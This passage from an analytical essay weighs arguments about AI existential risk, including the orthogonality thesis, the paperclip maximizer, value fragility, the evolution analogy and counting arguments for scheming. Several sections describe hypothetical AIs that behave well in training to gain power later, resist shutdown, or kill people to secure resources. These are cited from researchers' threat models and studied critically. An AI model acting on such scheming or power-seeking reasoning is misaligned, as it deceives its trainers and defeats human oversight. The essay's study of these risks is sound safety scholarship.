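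The 1 in the table's first row is also a simplification, because it holds only if a perfectly moral machine would leave people safe. Häggström points out that it might not, if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains probably turn matter into pleasure inefficiently, so a moral machine might replace them with something better. Bostrom took this seriously enough to suggest a compromise in which the machine converts nearly all of the universe into matter that produces pleasure and leaves people the Milky Way.

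### One machine or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a different reason to doubt the paperclip case. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk (by which they mean the risk of human extinction) from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, because a machine would need that to escape human control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

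They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and it is harmless because it considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

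Häggström answers that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will keep it from believing so. If a paperclip maximizer considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would judge the switch by its present goal, as Bostrom argued, and usually decide against it. Dung similarly distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having a motive to change it. Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which would contradict the Tall Order.

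The reply is persuasive for a machine that has one fixed goal and judges everything by it. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger against machines that are more like people, with several conflicting goals. But if they are completely right and the paperclip maximizer is impossible, entailment might regain some credence, while the ratio of optimism to neutrality would stay at 4 to 3. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals and improve them, but this doesn't show that reflection guarantees better goals, since people also talk themselves into worse ones.

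### One name for three claims

A bare possibility has little effect on a claim about likelihood, yet people often cite the orthogonality thesis when arguing about how likely disaster is. In 2022 a critic in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of effort into AI risk, blamed this on people using the name for three different claims. The weakest is that high intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal, so AI won't necessarily be friendly. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship in practice, so trying to make AI safe is extremely unlikely to work. According to the critic, the classic papers argue for the weakest claim in language that suggests the others, and people then defend the weakest claim but draw conclusions from the stronger ones.

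The critic tried to measure the confusion with two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But someone pointed out that "no relationship" could also mean that neither strictly implies the other. In the second poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. An early comment under that poll had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. With so few respondents and such different results, the polls mostly show how much the wording matters. The critic guessed that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who knew the thesis gave it the strongest reading.

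Even if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, it wouldn't follow that alignment will fail. Independence among systems trained in the same way would mean that

P(compatible | this training, higher intelligence) = P(compatible | this training).

If the right-hand side is 0.9, so is the left. An optimist should welcome this independence, since it would mean that making a system smarter doesn't spoil the values it learned in training. Independence leads to near-certain failure only if compatible goals are rare among the goals that training might produce, and people usually support that claim by counting possible goals.

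### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the thesis reply that they never meant it as a forecast. They wanted to shift the burden of proof onto people who assumed that a smart machine would be good, which was also Armstrong's stated aim. Arbital contrasts the thesis with "inevitabilist" views, such as that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life whatever its designers do. The entry gives two reasons for caring about orthogonality: it is possible to build a nice AI, and an AI won't correct itself if its designers try to make it nice and fail. Neither is an estimate of how often designers will fail. A defender commenting on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* complains that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the thesis to claim more than it does.

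Yudkowsky's summary of the case, written in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, partly fits this. He lists orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the chance of rapid gains in capability, and concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He says in the next sentence that there are further reasons why the problem might be difficult, though critics have quoted the list as if he thought it showed that the problem was hard. But he also concludes from the list that AI does harmful things by default, which is more than a claim about what is possible.

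The defenders' reply fairly describes what the thesis was for, and that limits how anyone can use the thesis now. Shifting the burden of proof works against people who have offered no argument. Wentworth, Pope and Belrose, and Cosmos Institute have all argued from training instead of intelligence, so reminding them that intelligence guarantees nothing does not rebut their arguments. A burden of proof is also not a probability. If an optimist's argument fails, her reader should go back to whatever estimate the remaining evidence supports, which could be 0.5 or something quite different.

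### When the optimist is relying on entailment

An imagined case should still change an optimist's mind in some circumstances. One is when she believes, without having noticed, that intelligence entails good values. She may say that her confidence comes from the training data when part of it comes from this belief.

People probably often make this mistake. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports experiments in which people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. The woman in the worked example would make the same mistake if she reported her 0.81 as a judgement about human data. About eight percentage points of it would depend on a guarantee that the thought experiment removes, so she should subtract them.

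To use the paperclip maximizer against an optimist, a critic has to show that her optimism depends on the claim that intelligence entails good values. One way is to ask how confident she would be in the values of an equally intelligent system that had never learned from people. If she is almost as confident about that system, her optimism can't depend much on the human data. Many published optimists would pass this test, because their arguments depend on what models absorb from people and how developers correct those models.

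The test is less useful when someone believes only that intelligence makes good goals likely, not that it guarantees them. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove the first ability without damaging the second. As Dung reads him, this would make a superintelligence very likely, though not certain, to have good goals. Dung concedes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip maximizer therefore refutes neither Railton's view nor optimism from human data. Dung's better objection is that Railton's evidence concerns moral ability, and a machine could have that ability without caring.

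### When the outcome was missing from the list

Bayes' rule redistributes confidence only among the possibilities someone has already listed. Imagine an optimist who gives a powerful AI a 0.9 probability of being kind and a 0.1 probability of being malicious, and who has never thought of a machine that destroys people without malice. The paperclip maximizer is a new possibility for her, and she needs to move some probability to it from the other two.

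Some of the older stories supplied such news very well. Müller and Cannon retell one from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about a computer told to get as good as possible at chess. The computer works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no chance of anyone switching it off. It might eventually decide that the safest plan is to kill everyone. Someone checking a chess computer for signs of hostility would have missed this danger.

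The story can't establish how much probability the new outcome deserves, or which of the optimist's other outcomes should lose probability to it. If she gives it 0.05 and scales down her other two outcomes in proportion, her figure for a kind machine falls from 0.9 to 0.855. If she decides that indifference was what worried her when she wrote "malicious", the 0.9 doesn't change. To choose between these, she needs to know something about how training could produce an indifferent machine.

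The paperclip maximizer is also no longer surprising. It was new in 2003, but most of today's optimists have heard of it, and several formed their views by arguing against it. Repeating it won't show them anything they had missed, though a new thought experiment might.

### When the losses are very large

An unlikely disaster can still be worth preventing if it is bad enough, even if the optimist is right that it is unlikely. Someone who is 90 percent confident that a system will have compatible values accepts a 10 percent chance that it won't, and most people wouldn't board a plane that had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

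Häggström comes close to deriving such an argument from possibility alone. He observes that a risk is a nonzero probability of something going wrong. Doubts about the paperclip case lower the probability of catastrophe but don't bring it to zero, so superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk. In that sense of "risk", the conclusion is hard to deny but weak. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon's summary of his paper with Müller, draws an equally weak conclusion from the two premises: a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. Häggström knows that "nonzero" tends to suggest "tiny", and he says in a footnote that he isn't arguing in the style of Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but he bases that figure on a book-length argument,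 not on the paperclip maximizer.

Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, also appeal to the stakes. They might have made a mistake somewhere, they write, and the possible loss is so large that the risk is worth investigating anyway. That is reasonable, and it asks for very little, since a few philosophers' time is cheap. More expensive precautions need better numbers. Suppose that a precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by r, that the catastrophe would cost L, and that the precaution costs c, with L and c measured in the same units. On a simple expected-value calculation it is worth taking when

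r × L > c.

If L is the death of eight billion people, lowering the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which would justify great expense. Lowering it by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life. Both reductions are consistent with the disaster being possible, so knowing that it is possible isn't enough to decide which precautions to pay for.

The value of r also depends on whether anything people do now will help. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel warns against assuming that it will. Electricity and the steam engine changed the world enormously, but it's hard to say what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go better in a way that would still matter today. Garfinkel still thought AI safety work was unusually promising, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were doing it with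 the long run in mind. He was arguing that the work was neglected and had a plausible chance of making a difference, and imagining a possible machine can't establish either.

Letting a bare possibility decide is also a problem because it is just as easy to imagine a case in which caution kills everyone, say by delaying an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. Without some estimate of how likely each case is, the two cancel out. With estimates, large stakes can matter a lot to what people should do, but they don't make human data any less likely to produce compatible values.

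### When the case shows a route

An imagined case counts most directly against an optimist when it shows how developers' actual training methods would lead to the bad outcome without a strange accident. The case is then a rough causal model, which can change the chance of 0.9 itself.

Bostrom's original story, with its hand-written goal, doesn't do this. Garfinkel described the popular version, in which a paperclip factory owner finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep with a slot for a goal. It bothered him that the machine is already highly capable before anyone gives it a goal, whereas developers usually shape a system's behaviour with feedback as it becomes more capable. It also bothered him that the story depends on human preferences being too subtle to write down, although machines had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can fully specify either. He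 accepted that thought experiments like this have some force, but was unsure how strong they are as evidence.

Garfinkel said he was not a technical researcher, and his reply about subtlety is only a partial answer. Language models have since learned very subtle things about human preferences, but Samin's objection remains that knowing these preferences is not the same as caring about them. The point about the order of events has held up better. A developer who gives feedback throughout training has many chances to notice a problem, so a critic has to explain why the feedback would miss it.

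Dung gives a more realistic argument based on reinforcement learning, in which designers choose a reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. He argues that something like orthogonality holds in practice, because designers can train a system to be excellent at maximizing almost any reward function, however pointless. For example, some programs trained to play video games learned to earn reward at a superhuman level by going round in circles forever, though they were useless at playing the game. Dung notes that commercial language models go through reinforcement learning too.

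This improves on the doorstep machine because it involves a method that developers use and a failure that has happened. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real tasks from just any reward function. If it couldn't, the need for broad ability would limit which goals it might end up with. He also grants that his argument doesn't settle how hard it is to give an advanced system good goals on purpose. Optimists claim it makes a difference that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rewards it, whereas a video-game program starts with no knowledge of people and learns only from a score.

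An optimist's estimate may already allow for even an easy route to incompatible values. Suppose that one training run in five contains a certain mistake, and that half of the runs with the mistake produce incompatible values. The resulting failure rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is what an optimist who puts the chance of success at 0.9 already expects. To lower her estimate, a critic has to show that the mistake is more common than she thought, that it does more damage, or that she left it out when she arrived at 0.9.

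### Whether the goal would last

For the paperclip scenario to happen, the machine must also keep its goal while it becomes vastly more intelligent. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a genius paperclip maximizer is a possible mind, but disputes that realistic training, competition and self-modification would leave a machine with such a crude goal. On this view, the paperclip maximizer is a fair illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but it also leads readers to accept, without an argument, that a stupid goal would survive any amount of reflection.

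The author's case against the second job is that keeping such a goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human concept for a piece of bent wire, so each time the machine replaces its picture of physics with a deeper one, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It must also defend itself against rivals that value intelligence for its own sake and don't have this extra work. The author expects the rivals to win over a long competition.

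Arbital gives the usual answer, that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources as well as anyone because it sees that these lead to more paperclips. The author grants this but thinks it leaves open which kind of machine would survive selection. That is true, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of a disadvantage keeping the goal would be, and for a superintelligence it might be tiny. One reader objected that competition doesn't always favour intelligence, since ants do very well, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

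The author considers the real crux to be another objection, that a stupid goal may only need to win once. A machine that gained a decisive lead could end the competition by suppressing its rivals. The author answers that keeping such a lead forever would take enormous intelligence. This doesn't seem to help much, because a paperclip maximizer could use all that intelligence to guard its paperclips. The author helpfully names results that would count against the essay's view, including increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, and narrow-minded agents that regularly beat those that pursue intelligence. People could look for these results, so how durable a goal is remains an empirical question that the thought experiment can't answer.

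If the essay is right, optimists shouldn't take much comfort from it. Its author expects selection to favour the pursuit of more intelligence, not human morality, and says that a real superintelligence might be indifferent to whether people survive. An optimist who accepts this argument against the paperclip maximizer needs to explain why the same competition would leave intact a concern for people that a machine had learned from human data.

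## Test the thought experiments about machines that learn from people

Optimists can set the paperclip maximizer aside because nobody trained it. That objection doesn't apply to several other thought experiments, most of them from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues, in which a machine learns its values. Each relies on a premise about how learning works, and that premise needs its own support.

### The smiling faces

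In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then incorporate what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic emotional values, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for unhappiness. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky defends his prediction that a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

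Hibbard (2006) had already objected to the prediction in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person.

Yudkowsky answers that telling two images apart is easy, but deciding which one belongs with the training examples is a different problem, because the examples don't determine the answer. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of "smile" sorts every image into smiles and non-smiles, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Training on k labelled images fixes k of the N answers and leaves 2^(N − k) concepts that fit the data perfectly. Some of those count a molecular smiley face as a smile. The concept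 the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to generalise in one way when the data allow many.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every learner. A child who has seen a few hundred smiles faces the same surplus of concepts and still learns what a smile is. Yudkowsky's smiley-face example therefore also needs the premise that the machine's inductive bias will differ from ours in a way that matters. He supports this premise with a story about US Army researchers who supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified all 100 photos held back for testing, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never found a source for the story and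 that it may not be true. Later in the same thread, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was relying on examples that fail trivially instead of demonstrating a general problem.

The evidence since then is mixed. Yudkowsky made fun of the idea that a neural network could learn to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves, but programs such as AlphaZero later learned to do something close to that, helped by a search through possible moves. Image classifiers handle most new photographs well, but they misclassify specially altered images that wouldn't fool a person, so their concepts differ from ours in unusual cases.

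Language models also learn from different data than the machines in these thought experiments. Yudkowsky's best example of missing information is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help a machine decide her case, since nobody then had to think about life support. This is a good objection to learning from labelled pictures, but a language model also learns from what people have written about forced smiles and from their arguments about cases like hers. It will still face cases that nobody has argued about yet.

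Yudkowsky thinks the plan would fail even with a flawless smile recogniser, because a powerful enough machine would wire real human faces into permanent smiles. In this case the machine recognises smiles perfectly, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Hibbard had revised the plan in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. A version in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that the method would seem to work early on, because the machine would make real people smile. These versions depend less on how machines learn than on what happens when a machine maximises a learned measure.

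### Knowing and caring

*Magical Categories* describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to a machine. Language models seem to have made a lot of progress on that. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore think alignment is easier than they used to.

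Barnett divides the old problem into two tasks: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximizing it. He reads MIRI's earlier writing as treating both as hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Nate Soares said the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room was "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Mickey's order left out nearly everything else he cared about. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, usually did what people meant by their instructions and gave sensible answers when they asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett thinks this put it on track to do the first task about as well as a human could.

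MIRI's defenders reply that they never doubted an AI could understand human values. Soares remembered people arguing that an AI could obviously learn what it needed to know about value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that they never expected an AI to lack understanding, and he later said his own wording had led many readers to think he claimed otherwise. He argues that an AI that merely understands values might lie about them or keep quiet, whereas people can consult GPT-4's judgements and use them. One critic answered that a program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model can review far more decisions than a stranger could, with far more context. But having a source of moral judgement is still different from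 having a powerful system that acts on it.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science in general. This matters because machines came to understand human values while they could still be corrected, so developers can use that understanding in training. If it had come only once machines were too powerful to correct, it would have been too late for that.

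GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence about whether it cares about morality. Developers rewarded good answers, so a model would give them whether or not it cared, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Good behaviour in situations unlike those in training is better evidence, because a model that didn't care would be more likely to behave badly there. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be faking, or predicting human morality without caring about it, but he finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalised roughly as one would expect in a person. Repeating that a model can understand morality without caring about it doesn't answer him, because he has already allowed for that and is comparing probabilities.

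In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares imagines training an AI on a huge record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. The AI learns to think as he did, and eventually concludes, as he might have in its position, that it isn't human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should find out what it really wants before it helps them. What it finds may not be what von Neumann wanted. This assumes that training would copy his way of thinking while the AI's wants came from something else. Soares doesn't argue for that split here, and an AI that imitated von Neumann across many situations would also imitate what he cared about in them. Still, Soares is worried about what the AI would do on discovering that it is an AI, and von Neumann left no record of what he would do in that situation.

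Quintin Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread him and Nora Belrose. He said they had argued that human values are easy for a network to connect to its decisions, and easier than the alternatives, not just that an AI will know those values. They concluded that a network growing in ability would be aligned before it was dangerous. Their argument also rests on a premise about learning, which experiments could test.

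### Ice cream and birth control

Soares draws on human evolution for a more general reason to expect that a machine could know what people want without caring about it. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people who understand this still use birth control. Selection also gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to ice cream and to sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to passages quoted in Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, they expect that AI companies "won't get what they trained for", and that an AI which seems subservient while it is weak may later invent a sucralose version of subservience.

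Barnett and his co-authors' objection to the book applies here. Selection could act only through the genome, so nothing corrected a craving for ice cream as it formed, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network while it learns. Pope thinks inferring facts about machine learning from evolution is almost as absurd as inferring facts about cheesy humour from dairy products.

Carlsmith adds that natural selection couldn't direct people's motives towards genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts like honesty and harmlessness from human data in pre-training, before developers start shaping its behaviour, so they can try to direct its motives towards those concepts. He allows that a model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to structure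 its motives.

Both differences weaken the analogy, but they don't remove Samin's objection that gradient descent responds only to the score. If one version of a network cares about being honest, another cares about seeming honest to the raters, and both behave identically in training, they get the same score. Which version training produces will depend on which is easier to reach from the network's starting point.

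In a dialogue with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an everyday example of this. A small child who tries to steal a cookie could learn "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". He is five and not very bright, so he gets caught even when he thinks he won't, settles on "never steal" and never revisits it. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had tried to create a new kind of human with this sort of training and failed because people have instincts. That is a fair reply about children, but its implications are less clear for a language model, which has no evolved instincts either to resist the lesson or to support it.

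The analogy also affects what we can learn about superintelligence from today's models. Soares compares trusting them to training squirrels to reproduce, seeing that they do it well, and doubting that they would ever invent birth control. Ordinary squirrels wouldn't invent it, but much cleverer ones might. If he is right, good behaviour from current models is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often discount only the reassuring evidence. They count Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy.

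### Why a small error might be a disaster

Suppose training teaches a system most, but not all, of what people value. The fear that such a small gap would lead a powerful system to cause a catastrophe is named after Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*.

For example, suppose people value two goods, x and y (say, comfort and freedom), and have 100 units of resources to divide between them. Their welfare is U = √(xy), which is zero if either good is missing and highest at 50 units each. A system has learned to value x but not y. It starts from the even split and moves as many units as it can from y to x.

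| Units moved | x | y | Human welfare U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 30 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 49 | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The system has the same flaw in every row, and only its power changes. When it can move only ten units, people lose 2 percent of their welfare and might not notice. When it has full control, it drives y to zero, which reduces U to zero.

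The result depends on how I set up the numbers. If the system undervalues y without ignoring it, and maximizes x^0.9 × y^0.1, it stops at x = 90 and y = 10, which leaves people with a welfare of 30. If people could happily replace one good with the other, so that U = (x + y)/2, ignoring y would not reduce their welfare. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* raises the question of why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong. In this example, the error is catastrophic when the system leaves a good out completely, nothing else can replace that good, and nobody can stop the system before it reaches the last row.

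In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a preference for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to instil every other value could probably fix the omission. They also distinguish a value the system has only in part from one it has in full but with a low weight, which is the difference between the bottom row and the system that stopped at 90 and 10.

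Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that cared a little about people might not save anyone. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes are people. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these as examples, not predictions. The examples show that "caring a little" can mean many things, but not that a system that had learned the phrase from human writing would settle on one of the terrible meanings.

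They concede in a footnote that nobody has to list every human value and load each one separately, because an AI could in theory have the single aim of doing what people mean. They think giving an AI that aim is still far too hard for current methods, which they regard as coarse and indirect. But the concession removes one reason to think that some value must be left out, which is that there are too many to list.

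### What learned faces show

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives another reason to doubt that learning leaves out something essential. Anyone who tried to write down exactly what makes a face look right would forget something, yet image generators learn faces from photographs well enough to produce convincing new ones. Human values may also be too complicated to specify but possible to learn.

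Critics answered that a generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful planner looks for whatever scores highest. Searching for the image that a face-detecting network rates as most face-like is likely to produce a nightmarish pattern that no person would call a face. Grace's defenders said that nobody uses the generators this way, and that she was making a point about what learning captures. Another objection is that people are excellent judges of faces but much worse judges of whether a plan will improve the world, so examples of good plans will contain more mistakes than examples of faces.

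I think Grace's example weakens the premise about the missing good, because it shows that a system can learn an enormous amount of detail that nobody specified. But it doesn't show that the learned version will still be accurate in the most extreme case a search can find, and the molecular smiley faces story was about such a search.

Developers have some control over how far the search goes. When they train a language model on human feedback, they often have it maximize

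average r − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model they started from. KL is a measure of how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the penalty for moving. A high β keeps the answers close to ones the original model might have given. It also limits how much better they can get, which is a real cost if people want the system to do things that nobody has done before.

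### The monkeys and the typewriters

On the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares directly address optimism from human data in *If AIs are trained on human data*. Asked whether such training makes an AI more likely to care about what people care about, they begin, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the situation to a million monkeys trying to type the works of Shakespeare. If you ask only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct each typo to the nearest real word, the monkeys' chances become astronomically better but are still astronomically bad.

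This is true of monkeys, but it depends heavily on the typists being monkeys. Suppose the act is roughly 30,000 characters long and a typist gets each character right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is then p^30,000. For a monkey with 27 keys, that is about 1 in 10^43,000. If p rises to one half, the chance is far higher but still negligible, at about 1 in 10^9,000. At p = 0.9999 it is 5 percent, and at p = 0.99999 it is 74 percent.

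An astronomical improvement can therefore leave the odds hopeless or make them good, depending on how accurate training is. The comparison rests on the unsupported assumption that training isn't accurate enough. *Hamlet* is also an awkward choice of target, since language models have learned from the text of the play and can reproduce parts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that reciting a text shows knowledge, while their claim is about motives. That's a reasonable distinction, but then the comparison with monkeys doesn't support their claim.

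The rest of their answer is that modern AIs run on a tangle of machinery, that a smarter AI would steer towards wherever its many internal forces balanced out, and that it would have to care about people in exactly the right way. They mention that chatbots seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. Unlike the monkey example, this is evidence about real systems, but one disturbing habit isn't enough to show that human data doesn't help much. For the larger claims they rely on the evolution analogy and the fragility of value.

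Hanson, an economist, thinks these arguments prove far too much. He paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming in their book that knowing how a mind was trained or selected tells you little about what it will want later, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Hanson points out that this also applies to human descendants. Culture and selection will change them, they will be far more powerful than we are, and we can't predict what they will want. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to kill anyone weaker, and we should prevent them from existing.

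He considers two possible differences between AIs and our descendants. AIs might change faster, but he expects cultural change to be pretty fast too and doesn't see why clock time should matter. Humans might be less pliable, but he thinks culture makes them quite pliable. He also doubts that all influence over AIs must come early, since people might spend a long time responding to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

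A reply under Hanson's review compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and an engine will fail if its blueprint is changed at random, but a competent engineer can change the blueprint safely. Similarly, creatures who love fun can preserve it by deliberately making other creatures who love it. This answers part of the charge, because human parents do pass on a great deal, including genes. It also shifts the disagreement to a more useful question, whether developers understand enough about what their training does to be like the engineer. Developers don't change their models at random, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they understand far too little.

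### Motives that don't have to be exactly right

Carlsmith grants more to the pessimists than Hanson does. He accepts that current methods probably won't get an AI's long-term goals exactly right, and that a system that optimized extremely hard for imperfect goals would create a roughly worthless world. But he denies that anyone needs to build that system. He aims for an AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

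A maximizer judges an action by its results, whereas an AI with a rule against lying refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent five later. Carlsmith wants AIs to rule out taking power, resisting shutdown and disobeying instructions in the same way. In the two-good example, a rule against moving more than ten units without permission would limit the loss to 2 percent, although the system would still place no value on y.

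Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to try to take over because they think at least one of its many strange drives will probably be open-ended, so the AI could always use more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting something isn't enough to make an agent act. The AI might be strongly averse to seizing power, content with what it can get by behaving, or afraid of failing. One open-ended drive would be enough only if taking over the world had almost no downside for the AI, and he doesn't think that will be true of the first AIs capable enough to help with alignment research.

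The reply has limits, and Carlsmith states most of them himself. People will want some AIs that pursue results over years. An AI told to make money and obey the law will earn less than one that breaks the law and gets away with it, so its two motives conflict. A clever system may also look for the nearest strategy that its rules don't quite forbid, such as a way of taking units from y that doesn't count as moving them. He thinks strange motives make this harder to manage, because people will be less able to predict how the AI would apply a rule in a new situation. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs could be safe, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with alien drives to turn down power over people. If anyone has to rely on them, he wants that period to be short.

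## Check whether counting possible goals yields a probability

The thought experiments about learning machines each describe a particular way for training to go wrong. Critics of optimism often use a more general argument to move from the claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible to the claim that something like one is probable. They argue that almost all the goals a powerful system could have would be bad for people, so a trained system will probably have a bad one. This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is unlikely because few of the possible outcomes are of that kind.

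The argument assumes that most goals are bad for people, which Grace doubts. Most goals are very bad only in a system with a zealous drive to control the universe, and it isn't clear that training or economic pressure produces that kind of goal-directedness. A bookkeeping program that aims for neat columns and makes no plans beyond the ledger endangers no one. Values can also be compatible with human values without copying them, so the range of acceptable values is wider than human values alone. But most of the recent dispute is about the next step, which infers from the number of bad goals how likely a system is to get one.

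### From a narrow target to a probability of scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes the basic worry as the need to hit a narrow target. He thinks this is incomplete because it ignores how strongly training selects among possible goals. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories reliably build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random.

He then considers a version that takes selection into account. It concerns scheming, which means performing well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To score well, a non-schemer has to want coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these would give it a reason to behave well until it is free to act. So even among models that score well, there are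 more possible schemers than non-schemers. The conclusion of the strict counting argument is that, other things equal, training will select a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict argument, because training might favour non-schemers as a class however few there are. He relies more on a "hazy counting argument": there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so unless someone can explain why training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is unprincipled, but it accounts for a good part of his estimate of about a 25 percent chance of scheming. That estimate is for a goal-directed AI that is aware of its situation, somewhat better than humans, and trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

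### Why don't neural networks always overfit?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both arguments with a parody. To do well on new examples, a neural network has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, meaning it fits its training examples but misses the pattern behind them, can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. There are far more ways to overfit than to find the pattern, so by the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

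They work this out for a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The training set had only 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 of the assignments get all of those right. The share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet real networks learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

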